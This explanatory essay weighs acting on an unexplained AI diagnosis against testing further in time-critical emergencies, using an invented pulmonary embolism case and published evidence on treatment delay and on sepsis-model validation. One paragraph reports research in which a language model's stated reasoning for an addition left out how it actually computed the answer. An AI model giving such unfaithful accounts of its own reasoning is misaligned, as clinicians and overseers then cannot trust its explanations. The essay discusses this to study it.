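# Acting on an unexplained AI diagnosis or testing further when time is short

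## The choice between an immediate diagnosis and one with reasons

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that analyze vital signs, blood tests, images or notes and estimate which disease a patient has, often within seconds. Some of these systems give only an *unexplained diagnosis*, which is the name of a disease or its probability without reasons that a clinician can examine. If the disease kills quickly, the clinician has to choose between acting on the output and taking time to get reasons, and either choice can lead to the patient's death.

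Little has been written about this choice. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, reviewed 33 papers and found that most discussed general worries about AI (transparency, bias, accountability) but paid little attention to the urgency and high stakes that set emergency care apart. Emergency cases usually involve both, and the review suggests that urgency might justify looser standards for an AI system, while high stakes might call for stricter ones.

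### A patient in shock

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes into an emergency department breathless and confused, with a heart rate of 118 and a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) of 80. She is in shock, which means her circulation no longer supplies her organs with enough blood. Bleeding, severe infection and a heart attack can all cause shock, and each needs a different treatment. An AI system connected to the hospital's records flags a large pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking the arteries of the lungs, as the most likely cause, but gives no reasons. A CT scan would show whether she has the clot, but it takes 30 minutes.

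If the flag is right, she is in great danger. A large clot does its early harm by making the right side of the heart fail (*Imaging-Driven Risk Stratification and Endovascular Decision Pathways in Acute Pulmonary Embolism*). *Advancements in Pulmonary Embolism Management* reports that between 40% and 76.6% of such high-risk patients die in hospital. A clot-dissolving drug may save her, but it works throughout the body and also dissolves clots that are preventing bleeding. *2026 Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager et al., 2026), issued jointly by the main American heart associations and several other societies, cites a pooled analysis of 15 randomised trials in which 9.9% of patients given the drug bled severely and 1.7% bled inside the skull.

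The evidence for the drug's benefit is weak for a standard treatment. Creager and colleagues found four small trials in high-risk patients, with 224 people in all, and the pooled analysis showed only a trend towards fewer early deaths. They still judge the drug reasonable for patients in shock whose bleeding risk is acceptable. They advise against it for patients with an embolism whose circulation is stable and who fall outside the more severe categories, because the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit. If the invented patient has no clot, the drug exposes her to that risk without any benefit, and if her shock comes from internal bleeding, it could kill her.

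Doctors start heparin, which stops a clot from growing but does not dissolve it, without waiting for the tests to finish. So unless the clinician suspects bleeding, the hypothetical patient gets heparin immediately, and the only hard choice is whether to give the clot-dissolving drug.

### Explaining the model and examining the patient

Advice to "wait for reasons" could mean waiting for an explanation of the AI's output, for further testing of the patient, or for a clinician to review the case independently. These take different amounts of time and provide different information, but people debating AI in medicine often don't distinguish between them.

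An *explanation* is information about why the system gave this output for this patient. In the invented case, it might be a short list showing that the fast heart rate and low blood pressure raised the estimate most. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that machine-learning researchers use the word to refer to how a model works, not how the world works. The list could therefore describe the model accurately even if the patient's lungs are clear.

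*Further testing* means examining the patient for more evidence about the disease. Creager and colleagues accept a positive CT scan of the lung arteries as enough on its own to diagnose an embolism. If the scan shows a clot, the clot justifies giving the drug, and the clinician no longer needs to rely on the AI's output. If the arteries are clear, the clinician knows that the system was wrong about this patient, but not why. Either way, the model is as opaque as it was before the scan, but the clinician now has their own reasons for the decision.

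A doctor can also do a less conclusive test at the bedside, an ultrasound of the heart to look for strain on its right side. Creager and colleagues do not accept this as confirming or excluding an embolism. They give its specificity as 64%, so about 36 of every 100 patients without an embolism would test positive. The American College of Cardiology (2025), summarising several guidelines, reports that bedside ultrasound is nonetheless the suggested test for unstable patients when CT is not feasible. A real clinician would probably do the ultrasound on the invented patient while colleagues prepared the CT scanner, and would then be better informed but still unsure.

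In an *independent review*, the clinician re-examines the patient and the existing record and forms a separate judgement of what is wrong. A swollen calf would make a clot more likely, and black stools would suggest bleeding. The review does not require the scanner or access to the model, and a first pass takes a few minutes.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) found that many arguments for compulsory explanations mistakenly treat the use of an unexplained system as automated decision-making, or assume that the clinician relies on nothing else. Keeping the review in mind guards against this mistake. In the invented case, the clinician still makes the decision, and the flag is one piece of evidence to weigh alongside the blood pressure and the history.

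### Explicability and the words around it

The broader ethical demand is called *explicability*. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six sets of principles for AI, 47 principles in all, with the four traditionally used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's choices, and justice. They concluded that the four were not enough and added explicability as a fifth. It combines intelligibility, meaning an answer to "how does it work?", with accountability, meaning an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?" Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, specified that intelligibility is for non-experts, such as patients, as well as experts, such as engineers.

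An AI system can meet the demand for intelligibility or for clear responsibility without meeting both. The hospital treating the hypothetical patient may be able to name the system's manufacturer, the committee that approved it and the doctor on duty, even if none of them can trace how the system got from her readings to a diagnosis of embolism. Explaining that diagnosis would help make it intelligible but would not settle who is responsible for it.

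*Transparency* is a weaker demand than explainability. Ursin and colleagues (2021), writing about AI in radiology, treat transparency as mostly a duty not to withhold information, whereas explainability also requires an effort to make patients understand how a result came about. A company could therefore be transparent by publishing every number inside its model, yet explain nothing to clinicians or patients. *Interpretability*, as Rudin uses the word, is a property of a model whose form lets a person follow it. Other writers define these terms differently, and some use them interchangeably. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found no universal definition of explainability and no agreement on whether clinical AI needs it. Philosophers also dispute whether explicability is a duty in its own right or only a means to the four older principles of bioethics.

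### Why some models give no reasons

Rudin says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure would remedy secrecy, though it may be commercially unwelcome, but complexity is harder to remedy. A deep neural network takes in the patient's readings as numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using millions or billions of internal values set by an automatic training process. An engineer can print out every step. Blackman and Veerapen also accept that even the most complex program can be described completely, but the description would be too long and unwieldy for a person to understand.

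An *interpretable model*, at the other end, is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Emergency doctors have used such models for years and call them scores. The revised Geneva score for pulmonary embolism, which Creager and colleagues reproduce, gives one point for age over 65, three for an earlier clot in a deep vein, five for a heart rate of 95 or more, and points for a few other items. The invented patient is 58 and has a heart rate of 118, and nothing else on the list applies to her. She scores 5, which is in the intermediate band of 4 to 10.

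Anyone can check that result, though it does not decide anything, and see that blood pressure is not on the list. Her blood pressure is the most alarming fact about her, so the clinician knows to add it in. With an opaque model, the clinician cannot tell whether blood pressure has already been counted, and so doesn't know whether to adjust. Rudin describes judges in the same position. COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending, does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and many judges who use its output may not know that.

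Some developers keep the complicated model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards. This *post-hoc explanation* may not match what the model did. In radiology it is usually a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin prints heat maps for a photograph of a dog, and the map for the label "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such a map can show a doctor which part of the image mattered, but very little about how the model used that part.

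Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, readily write out reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons come from the same opaque network as the diagnosis and may not describe how the network reached it. Given the invented patient's record, a model might write that a clot is likely, citing the fast heart rate and low blood pressure. The clinician can check each of those claims against the patient, which helps with independent review.

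*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a model's explanation differing from how it reached its answer. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model, added 36 and 59. It combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. The explanation it gave when asked described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table. Medical researchers often overlook this possibility. Of the 35 medical papers in the paper's sample, 14 relied on written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, though the count is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

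A model's written reasoning can score highly even if it did not produce the diagnosis. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten language models on their diagnoses and on their written justifications, which were judged against an expert panel's reasoning. Over 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that correct diagnoses tend to come with medically sound reasons. The paper also takes it to rule out superficial pattern-matching, which seems too strong. A model that reached the right diagnosis by some shortcut, and then wrote the justification a textbook would give, would score well on both counts.

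### When time makes the choice hard

A decision is *time-critical* when its best available outcome worsens noticeably with each minute or hour of delay. A sprained ankle is not time-critical, however crowded the waiting room is. Pulmonary embolism with shock is generally considered time-critical, though nobody can say very precisely how quickly the outcome worsens. *Intervention in Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Zuin and Piazza, 2026) states that the best timing for reopening the lung arteries is not well defined.

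Even when time is short, the clinician may not face this dilemma. If a CT scan gave instant results, the clinician would order one. If the clot-dissolving drug were harmless, the clinician would give it on suspicion. Doctors already do this with heparin, which carries risks but is safe enough to start before the diagnosis is certain.

The dilemma would also disappear if the hospital had an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one, because its diagnosis would come with reasons. Researchers disagree about how often such a model exists. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, and reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as vital signs and blood results. For images, she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and argues only that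 some interpretability is possible without losing them. But Ursin and colleagues describe the trade-off as a technological fact. A hospital can find out for its own patients by comparing the two kinds of model before it buys one, since a clinician treating a patient in shock can only use the model the hospital already has.

If none of these alternatives is available, a clinician, or a hospital writing a rule for its clinicians, has a series of questions to answer. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

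1. How quickly does delay harm this patient? If 30 minutes makes little difference, the clinician can scan first.
2. How often is the system right about patients like this one, in this hospital?
3. Given those answers, and the harm the drug would do to someone without a clot, is it better to treat now or to test first?
4. Could an explanation of the output arrive in time, and could anything in it change the decision?
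5. If treating at once has the better expected result, is it also right to do so without reasons?
6. What would the patient choose, and what can a person in shock consent to?
7. What should the system display, and at what moment? The hospital has to settle this before the patient arrives.
8. Who answers for the result, and what does the record need to contain for anyone to judge the decision later?

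## Establishing how quickly delay harms the patient

A clinician estimates the harm from waiting by comparing how much good the treatment does if it starts now with how much it does if it starts later. The difference is the *cost of delay*. Horvitz and Seiver turned it into a formula in *Time-Critical Action* in the 1990s, while working on transport decisions for injured people.

Unless late treatment is itself harmful, delay can't do more harm than prompt treatment would have prevented. If a drug saves 5 of every 100 patients when doctors give it at once, giving it too late loses at most those 5. The harm also depends on what happens during the wait. The invented patient is already on heparin while staff prepare the scanner, so the relevant harm is from waiting 30 minutes on heparin, not 30 minutes without treatment.

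### Stroke, heart attack and cardiac arrest

Some of the best evidence on delay comes from stroke. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug or pull it out through a thin tube. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) pooled the records of 6,756 patients from nine randomised trials of the drug alteplase. A good outcome meant no significant disability three to six months later.

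| Time from stroke to treatment | Good outcome with the drug | Good outcome without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 32.9% | 23.1% | 9.8 points |
| 3 to 4.5 hours | 35.3% | 30.1% | 5.2 points |
| Over 4.5 hours | 32.6% | 30.6% | 2.0 points (could be chance) |

Stroke patients who got the drug within 3 hours did slightly worse than those who got it between 3 and 4.5 hours, because people with severe strokes tended to get treatment sooner. Outcomes in the untreated groups show that the early arrivals would have done much worse without the drug. Looking only at the treated patients could therefore lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that waiting does no harm.

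The drug did not reduce deaths. Within 90 days, 17.9% of treated patients and 16.5% of the others had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Delay mainly harms a stroke patient's prospects of living without disability.

The same seems to be true of clot removal. Saver, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke*, pooled five trials with 1,287 patients. Among the 390 patients whose blood flow doctors largely restored, each hour of delay was associated with 5.2 fewer people per 100 living independently at three months (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 8.3), but deaths did not clearly change. This hourly estimate is less secure than the comparison for the drug because it does not include an untreated group. Qiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*,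 also warn that trials select their patients closely and that such estimates may not apply to ordinary practice.

In the most urgent kind of heart attack, a clot completely blocks an artery of the heart, and doctors reopen it with a small balloon. The evidence on delay comes from following patients who happened to wait for different lengths of time. *Time Delay to Treatment and Mortality in Primary Angioplasty for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (De Luca et al., 2004) reports that, among 1,791 patients, each extra 30 minutes of delay raised the risk of dying within a year by about 7.5% in relative terms, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 15%.

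An average like that hides large differences between patients. Scholz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of treatment delay on mortality in ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, studied 12,675 patients in Germany. Every 10 minutes of delay was associated with 0.34 extra deaths per 100 patients whose circulation was stable, and 3.31 per 100 among those in shock who had not had a cardiac arrest.

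Delay does harm even faster in cardiac arrest, when the heart stops pumping. In *Predicting Survival from Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Larsen and colleagues (1993) fitted a straight line to the records of 1,667 patients. The line starts at 67% survival at the moment of collapse and falls by 5.5 percentage points for each minute without chest compressions, an electric shock or advanced care, reaching zero at about 12 minutes. The true curve must flatten out somewhere, so the 5.5-point figure is a rough guide to the first few minutes only.

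### Why the sepsis figures are disputed

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics are the treatment whose timing matters most. Estimates of how many additional deaths an hour's delay causes range from none to several per 100 patients.

The highest well-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from a 2006 study by Kumar. According to *Sepsis Stewardship*, it found that survival among 2,154 patients with septic shock fell by an average of 7.6% for every hour without antibiotics. Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017), in *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, point out that half of those patients waited 6 hours or more and that 56.2% died, which suggests older, slower care. Their own study covered 35,000 patients at 21 Californian emergency departments. An hour's delay was associated with 1.8 extra deaths per 100 patients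 in shock (confidence interval 0.8 to 3.0), but only 0.3 to 0.4 per 100 among patients with less severe sepsis.

*Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that the odds of death rose by 4% per hour of delay (interval 3% to 6%) among 49,331 patients in New York State. Yet *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, a study of 2,215 patients, found no increase overall (odds ratio 1.00 per hour, interval 0.97 to 1.03) and no clear increase among patients in shock.

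These studies are all observational, so they are biased by doctors treating the sickest patients first, a problem the stroke trials could avoid. In the Californian data, patients who got antibiotics within an hour had the highest death rate, 11.4%, compared with 9.5% for those treated in the second hour. There is no untreated group for comparison, and for ethical reasons there won't be one. Researchers have to adjust for severity statistically, and they can only adjust for what the hospital recorded.

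For some patients, even perfect records would not help establish how quickly delay does harm. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, published in January 2026, notes that doctors give antibiotics to the very sickest patients almost automatically. Hardly any equally ill patients have waited, so there are too few to compare them with.

Bias could also exaggerate the harm of delay, for example if a hospital that is slow with antibiotics is slow with everything else. Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could fully explain their result only if it were at least twice as common in patients whose initial care finished an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. These conditions are fairly demanding, but a hidden factor could meet them.

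Most of the evidence indicates that delay matters more in shock. *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, which followed 3,035 patients, found that antibiotics within an hour were associated with 34% lower odds of death for patients in shock. For patients without shock, the odds were 15% lower, which could have been due to chance.

The harm from delay may also depend on how certain the diagnosis is. In *Mortality and Antibiotic Timing in Deep Learning-Derived Surviving Sepsis Campaign Risk Groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) used two AI models to sort patients by their likelihood of sepsis and of shock. The published version reports that, once patients who developed shock within three hours were excluded, antibiotic timing made no difference where sepsis was only possible. Where it was probable, patients treated within an hour died least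 often. However, in the group most likely to have sepsis and develop shock, waiting more than an hour raised the odds of death by 42% at one health system but only 2% at the other, where the sample was much smaller.

### What half an hour costs

The hypothetical patient's scan takes 30 minutes, so the published figures are easier to apply if converted to harm per 30 minutes of delay. The conversion assumes that harm builds up at a constant rate.

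| Emergency | Cost of 30 minutes' delay, per 100 patients | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest without treatment | Everyone who could have survived | Larsen and colleagues |
| Heart attack with shock | About 10 deaths | Scholz and colleagues |
| Heart attack, stable circulation | About 1 death | Scholz and colleagues |
| Septic shock | About 1 death | Liu and colleagues |
| Sepsis without shock | About 0.2 deaths | Liu and colleagues |
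| Stroke, clot removal | 2 to 3 people lose their independence | Saver and colleagues |

No comparable rate exists for pulmonary embolism with shock. A clinician could estimate one from the most similar conditions, but the estimates range from 1 to 10 deaths per 100 patients for the half-hour delay. The upper estimate holds only if the clot-dissolving drug works about as well in embolism as balloon angioplasty does in a heart attack, which the four small trials supporting the drug can't establish. With a range this wide, it makes sense to check whether the decision changes between the two ends.

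In many illnesses, a short delay does little or no harm. Jalava and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 1,800 adults with apparently uncomplicated appendicitis to surgery within 8 hours or within 24 hours. The appendix burst in 8% of the first group and 9% of the second. If an AI system flags appendicitis of this kind without giving reasons, the surgeon has time to order a scan and ask a colleague.

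### Steady losses and deadlines

Harm from delay can grow at an even or uneven rate. Horvitz and Seiver describe three common patterns, and a clinician who mistakes one for another may rush unnecessarily or wait too long.

When harm builds steadily, a pattern called *urgency*, any further delay makes the patient worse off. In cardiac arrest, for example, saving a minute helps whether it is the first or the fifth.

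With a *deadline*, delay does little or no harm up to a certain point and a great deal afterwards. Paracetamol overdose is close to this pattern. The antidote protects the liver almost completely if the patient gets it within about 8 hours of the overdose, and less well after that. A doctor can wait for a blood test result if the patient arrives two hours after the overdose, but should start the antidote before the result is back if she arrives at seven and a half hours.

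An *uncertain deadline* is one whose time nobody knows exactly. Emberson and colleagues estimated that alteplase stops helping stroke patients 6.3 hours after the stroke, but the confidence interval ran from 5.0 to 13.8 hours. Stroke combines a steady loss of benefit with an uncertain deadline. Many patients also can't say when their symptoms began, so the clinician doesn't know how much time has already passed.

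In sepsis, the harm from delay may not rise at a steady rate either. The January 2026 study found that the advantage of early antibiotics faded as the delay approached three hours, and that risk climbed more steeply afterwards. The study came from a single hospital, so the three-hour mark is tentative.

The patient with the suspected embolism probably faces both a steady loss and an uncertain deadline. Her heart is under strain for as long as the clot stays in place, and it could stop at any moment. Average harm per half-hour describes the risk of a sudden arrest poorly. If her blood pressure starts to fall while she waits for the scan, the clinician should stop relying on the earlier estimate and decide again.

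### What faster AI flags have achieved

Because time matters in these emergencies, hospitals have bought AI systems that flag them sooner. Several studies have measured the minutes saved, but showing that patients end up better off has been much harder.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that looks for a blocked large artery on the brain scans of people with suspected stroke. Four Houston-area hospitals switched it on one at a time, on dates fixed in advance and in a mostly random order. Hospitals are always trying to speed up stroke care, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, improvements that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for effects of the software. The study's design guards against this common error.

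Among 243 patients who had clots removed, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.2). At 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use were living independently, compared with 32% of those treated without it. But the adjusted odds ratio was 1.3 with an interval of 0.42 to 4.0, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

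The trial was far too small to settle the matter. At Saver and colleagues' hourly rate, saving 11 minutes should let about 1 more patient in 100 live independently. MDedge, a medical news site, quotes a higher estimate from the same paper of 25 more patients per 1,000 for every 15 minutes saved between arrival and restored blood flow, or nearly 2 in 100 for 11 minutes. Reliably detecting a gain of 2 in 100 would take roughly 9,000 patients in each group.

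Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but 11 minutes can hardly explain so large a drop. Saver and colleagues' data suggest that even an hour's difference changes the number of deaths by at most a few per 100, and Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the explanation is not clear. They mention that the later patients had somewhat fewer blockages of the internal carotid artery and fewer serious bleeds, though either difference could be due to chance.

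The AI's diagnosis may not be what saved the time. The software came with a phone app that let the whole team see the scan and message each other, and staff may have moved faster because colleagues could see how much time had passed. Hospitals have saved similar amounts of time without AI. In *Effect of Workflow Improvements on Time to Endovascular Thrombectomy*, sharing images through the cloud was associated with a saving of 8 minutes, and assessing patients directly in the procedure room was associated with a saving of 13 minutes.

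A more recent study of the same software has a weaker design. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports faster treatment, but it compares patients treated before and after one hospital introduced the software (222 in total), and one co-author works for the manufacturer.

ARISE, a randomised trial of 43,234 patients in Taiwan, tested an AI system that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a heart attack (Lin et al., *NEJM AI*, 2024). In the intervention group, the system alerted cardiologists when an artery was probably blocked. Among emergency patients with a blocked artery, the median time from arrival to balloon treatment was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. If the German death rates apply, treating patients 14 minutes sooner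 would prevent about half a death per 100 stable patients and between 4 and 5 deaths per 100 patients in shock.

Adams and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five American hospitals. Their analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. They reported that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

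However, nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is typical, and take longer when the patient has several illnesses that are hard to tell apart. The difference is also large compared with Liu and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 extra deaths per 100 patients for each hour of delay in patients without shock. Some of the difference may well reflect which patients got a quick response.

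In these studies, the AI flag prompted a clinician to look at the scan, the electrocardiogram or the patient sooner, and the clinician then decided on treatment. They support using a flag to start review and testing earlier, which in the invented case would mean calling the CT team as soon as the flag appears. None tested giving a dangerous drug based on the flag alone.

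## Judging how far an unexplained diagnosis can be relied on

A clinician treating someone in shock can't find out at the bedside how often the AI system is right. The hospital has to measure this beforehand by comparing the system's outputs with what patients turned out to have. It can test the system on its own patients, check the stated probabilities against outcomes, look at different patient groups separately, test unusual cases and missing data, and keep measuring once staff use the system. None of this requires understanding how the model works. Whether good results justify acting on an unexplained diagnosis is a separate, moral question.

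### How common the disease is

Developers usually describe a diagnostic system by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease that it doesn't flag. The clinician needs a different number, the share of flagged people who have the disease. This *positive predictive value* also depends on the *base rate*, how common the disease is among the patients the system assesses.

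Suppose the system in the invented case has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the hospital runs it on 1,000 patients. The table shows the results if 30% of them have an embolism and if only 5% do. All the figures are invented.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an embolism | 300 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Patients without an embolism | 700 | 950 |
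| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged patient has an embolism | 270 of 340, or 79% | 45 of 140, or 32% |

If the sensitivity is *s*, the specificity is *c* and the base rate is *p*, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The base rate might be near 30% if the hospital runs the system only on breathless patients in shock, and near 5% if it runs it on everyone who arrives short of breath. With the same advertised accuracy, about four in five of the system's flags are correct in the first setting and about one in three in the second. Rounded to 80% and 30%, these figures are the starting points for calculating whether to treat the invented patient at once or scan her first.

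### Validation and the Epic sepsis model

*Validation* means measuring a system's performance on patients whose data were not used to build it, ideally where clinicians will use it. The history of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why hospitals shouldn't rely on the developer's own figures. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released the model in 2018. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

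Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*). They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63.

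The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what clinicians already knew. In the 2021 validation, it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with sepsis, whom clinicians had not treated promptly.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Co-author Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong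 but used a definition with little clinical meaning. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues later tested the model in two county emergency departments and found that random alerts would have had similar specificity (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version that hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That proportion is still low, largely because only about 3% of all patients had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100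 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

Even a careful validation may not measure what a clinician needs to know. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the new version at three Boston-area hospitals, where it ran silently, so its alerts could not influence treatment. Measured in the usual way, its AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. But this method uses a patient's highest score in the hours before sepsis began, and clinicians can't know in advance when that will be. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked for each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right. This result depends on the choice of eight hours, but it is closer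 to what a clinician wants to know when an alert appears.

### Calibration and differences between patients

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the patients given an 80% probability have the disease. A hospital can check this by grouping past patients by the probability the system gave them and counting how many in each group had the disease. The AUC can't replace this check because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every probability from a calibrated system, the AUC would stay the same but the probabilities would be too low. Calibration isn't enough either, because a system that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients with the disease from those without it.

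Some outputs look like probabilities but are not. The new Epic model scores patients from 0 to 100, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that the score is not an absolute probability of sepsis. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would set off an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at MetroHealth or Emory.

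A system can also perform well on average but much worse for some groups. At the Boston hospitals, the Epic model detected 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and 35% in those under 34, though the second figure is imprecise because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis. Alerts were correct more often for the youngest group (23%, against 14% for the oldest) because the model rarely flagged young patients without sepsis. Clinicians there would have had reason to take an alert about a young patient more seriously, and to be less reassured when there was none. The study found similar performance for men and women and across racial groups.

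The base-rate calculation kept sensitivity and specificity at 90% while the base rate changed, but in the Boston data specificity was 99% in the youngest group and 68% in the oldest. A hospital therefore has to count how often flags are right among patients like the one in question, because it can't rely on a figure calculated from the advertised accuracy and its own base rate.

The patients comparable to the invented one are people in shock with a suspected embolism, and there may not be many. A hospital would need roughly 60 such patients flagged by the AI to establish that about 80% of flags are right, give or take 10 percentage points. Collecting them could take years, and splitting them by age or sex would leave groups too small to draw conclusions from.

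### Unusual patients, missing data and drift

Some patients are unlike any in the data used to build the system. Software can compare a new patient's measurements with that data and warn the clinician if they fall far outside it. Blackman and Veerapen note that clinicians can also roughly check for themselves whether the data included people of the patient's age and background, but only if the developer publishes that information. Neither method can detect differences in characteristics that nobody recorded.

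The conditions in which staff collect the data can matter as much as the patient. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert eye doctors during development. But at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images impossible to grade.

In an emergency, the most common problem may be that test results aren't back yet. Epic advises against using its new sepsis score in the first hour unless a complete blood count is available. In the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded them. The published accuracy therefore doesn't apply to these patients, although they became ill soonest and might have benefited most from an early warning. The hospital would need to know how the invented system performs on vital signs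 alone before relying on it for a woman who has just arrived.

A system that passes every check when the hospital installs it may get worse later as patients, equipment or treatments change, which is called *drift*. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the model may have become less accurate because the patients had changed. But COVID-19 patients were also very ill, and even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff are overstretched. The number of alerts doesn't show which explanation is right, so the hospital has to compare alerts with final diagnoses, which takes longer.

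Using the system also distorts later measurements of its accuracy. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so a false alarm can be recorded as a correct prediction. Prompt treatment can also prevent organ damage, which makes a correct alert look false. Wong, Currey and colleagues say the problem has no standard solution. A silent trial like the one in Boston avoids it, but only until the hospital switches the alerts on.

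### How AI compares with physicians on emergency cases

The Epic model estimates the risk of one disease, whereas large language models can read a patient's notes and suggest any disease. Researchers have recently compared several large language models with physicians on real emergency cases.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine physicians, using the records of 79 randomly selected patients whom a Boston emergency department had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. At three stages of each patient's care, the model and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians, who couldn't tell which lists came from the AI, judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

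| Stage | Main information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Nurse's note, main complaint, vital signs | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | History, examination, scans, blood tests | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | Admitting team's history, examination and plan | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

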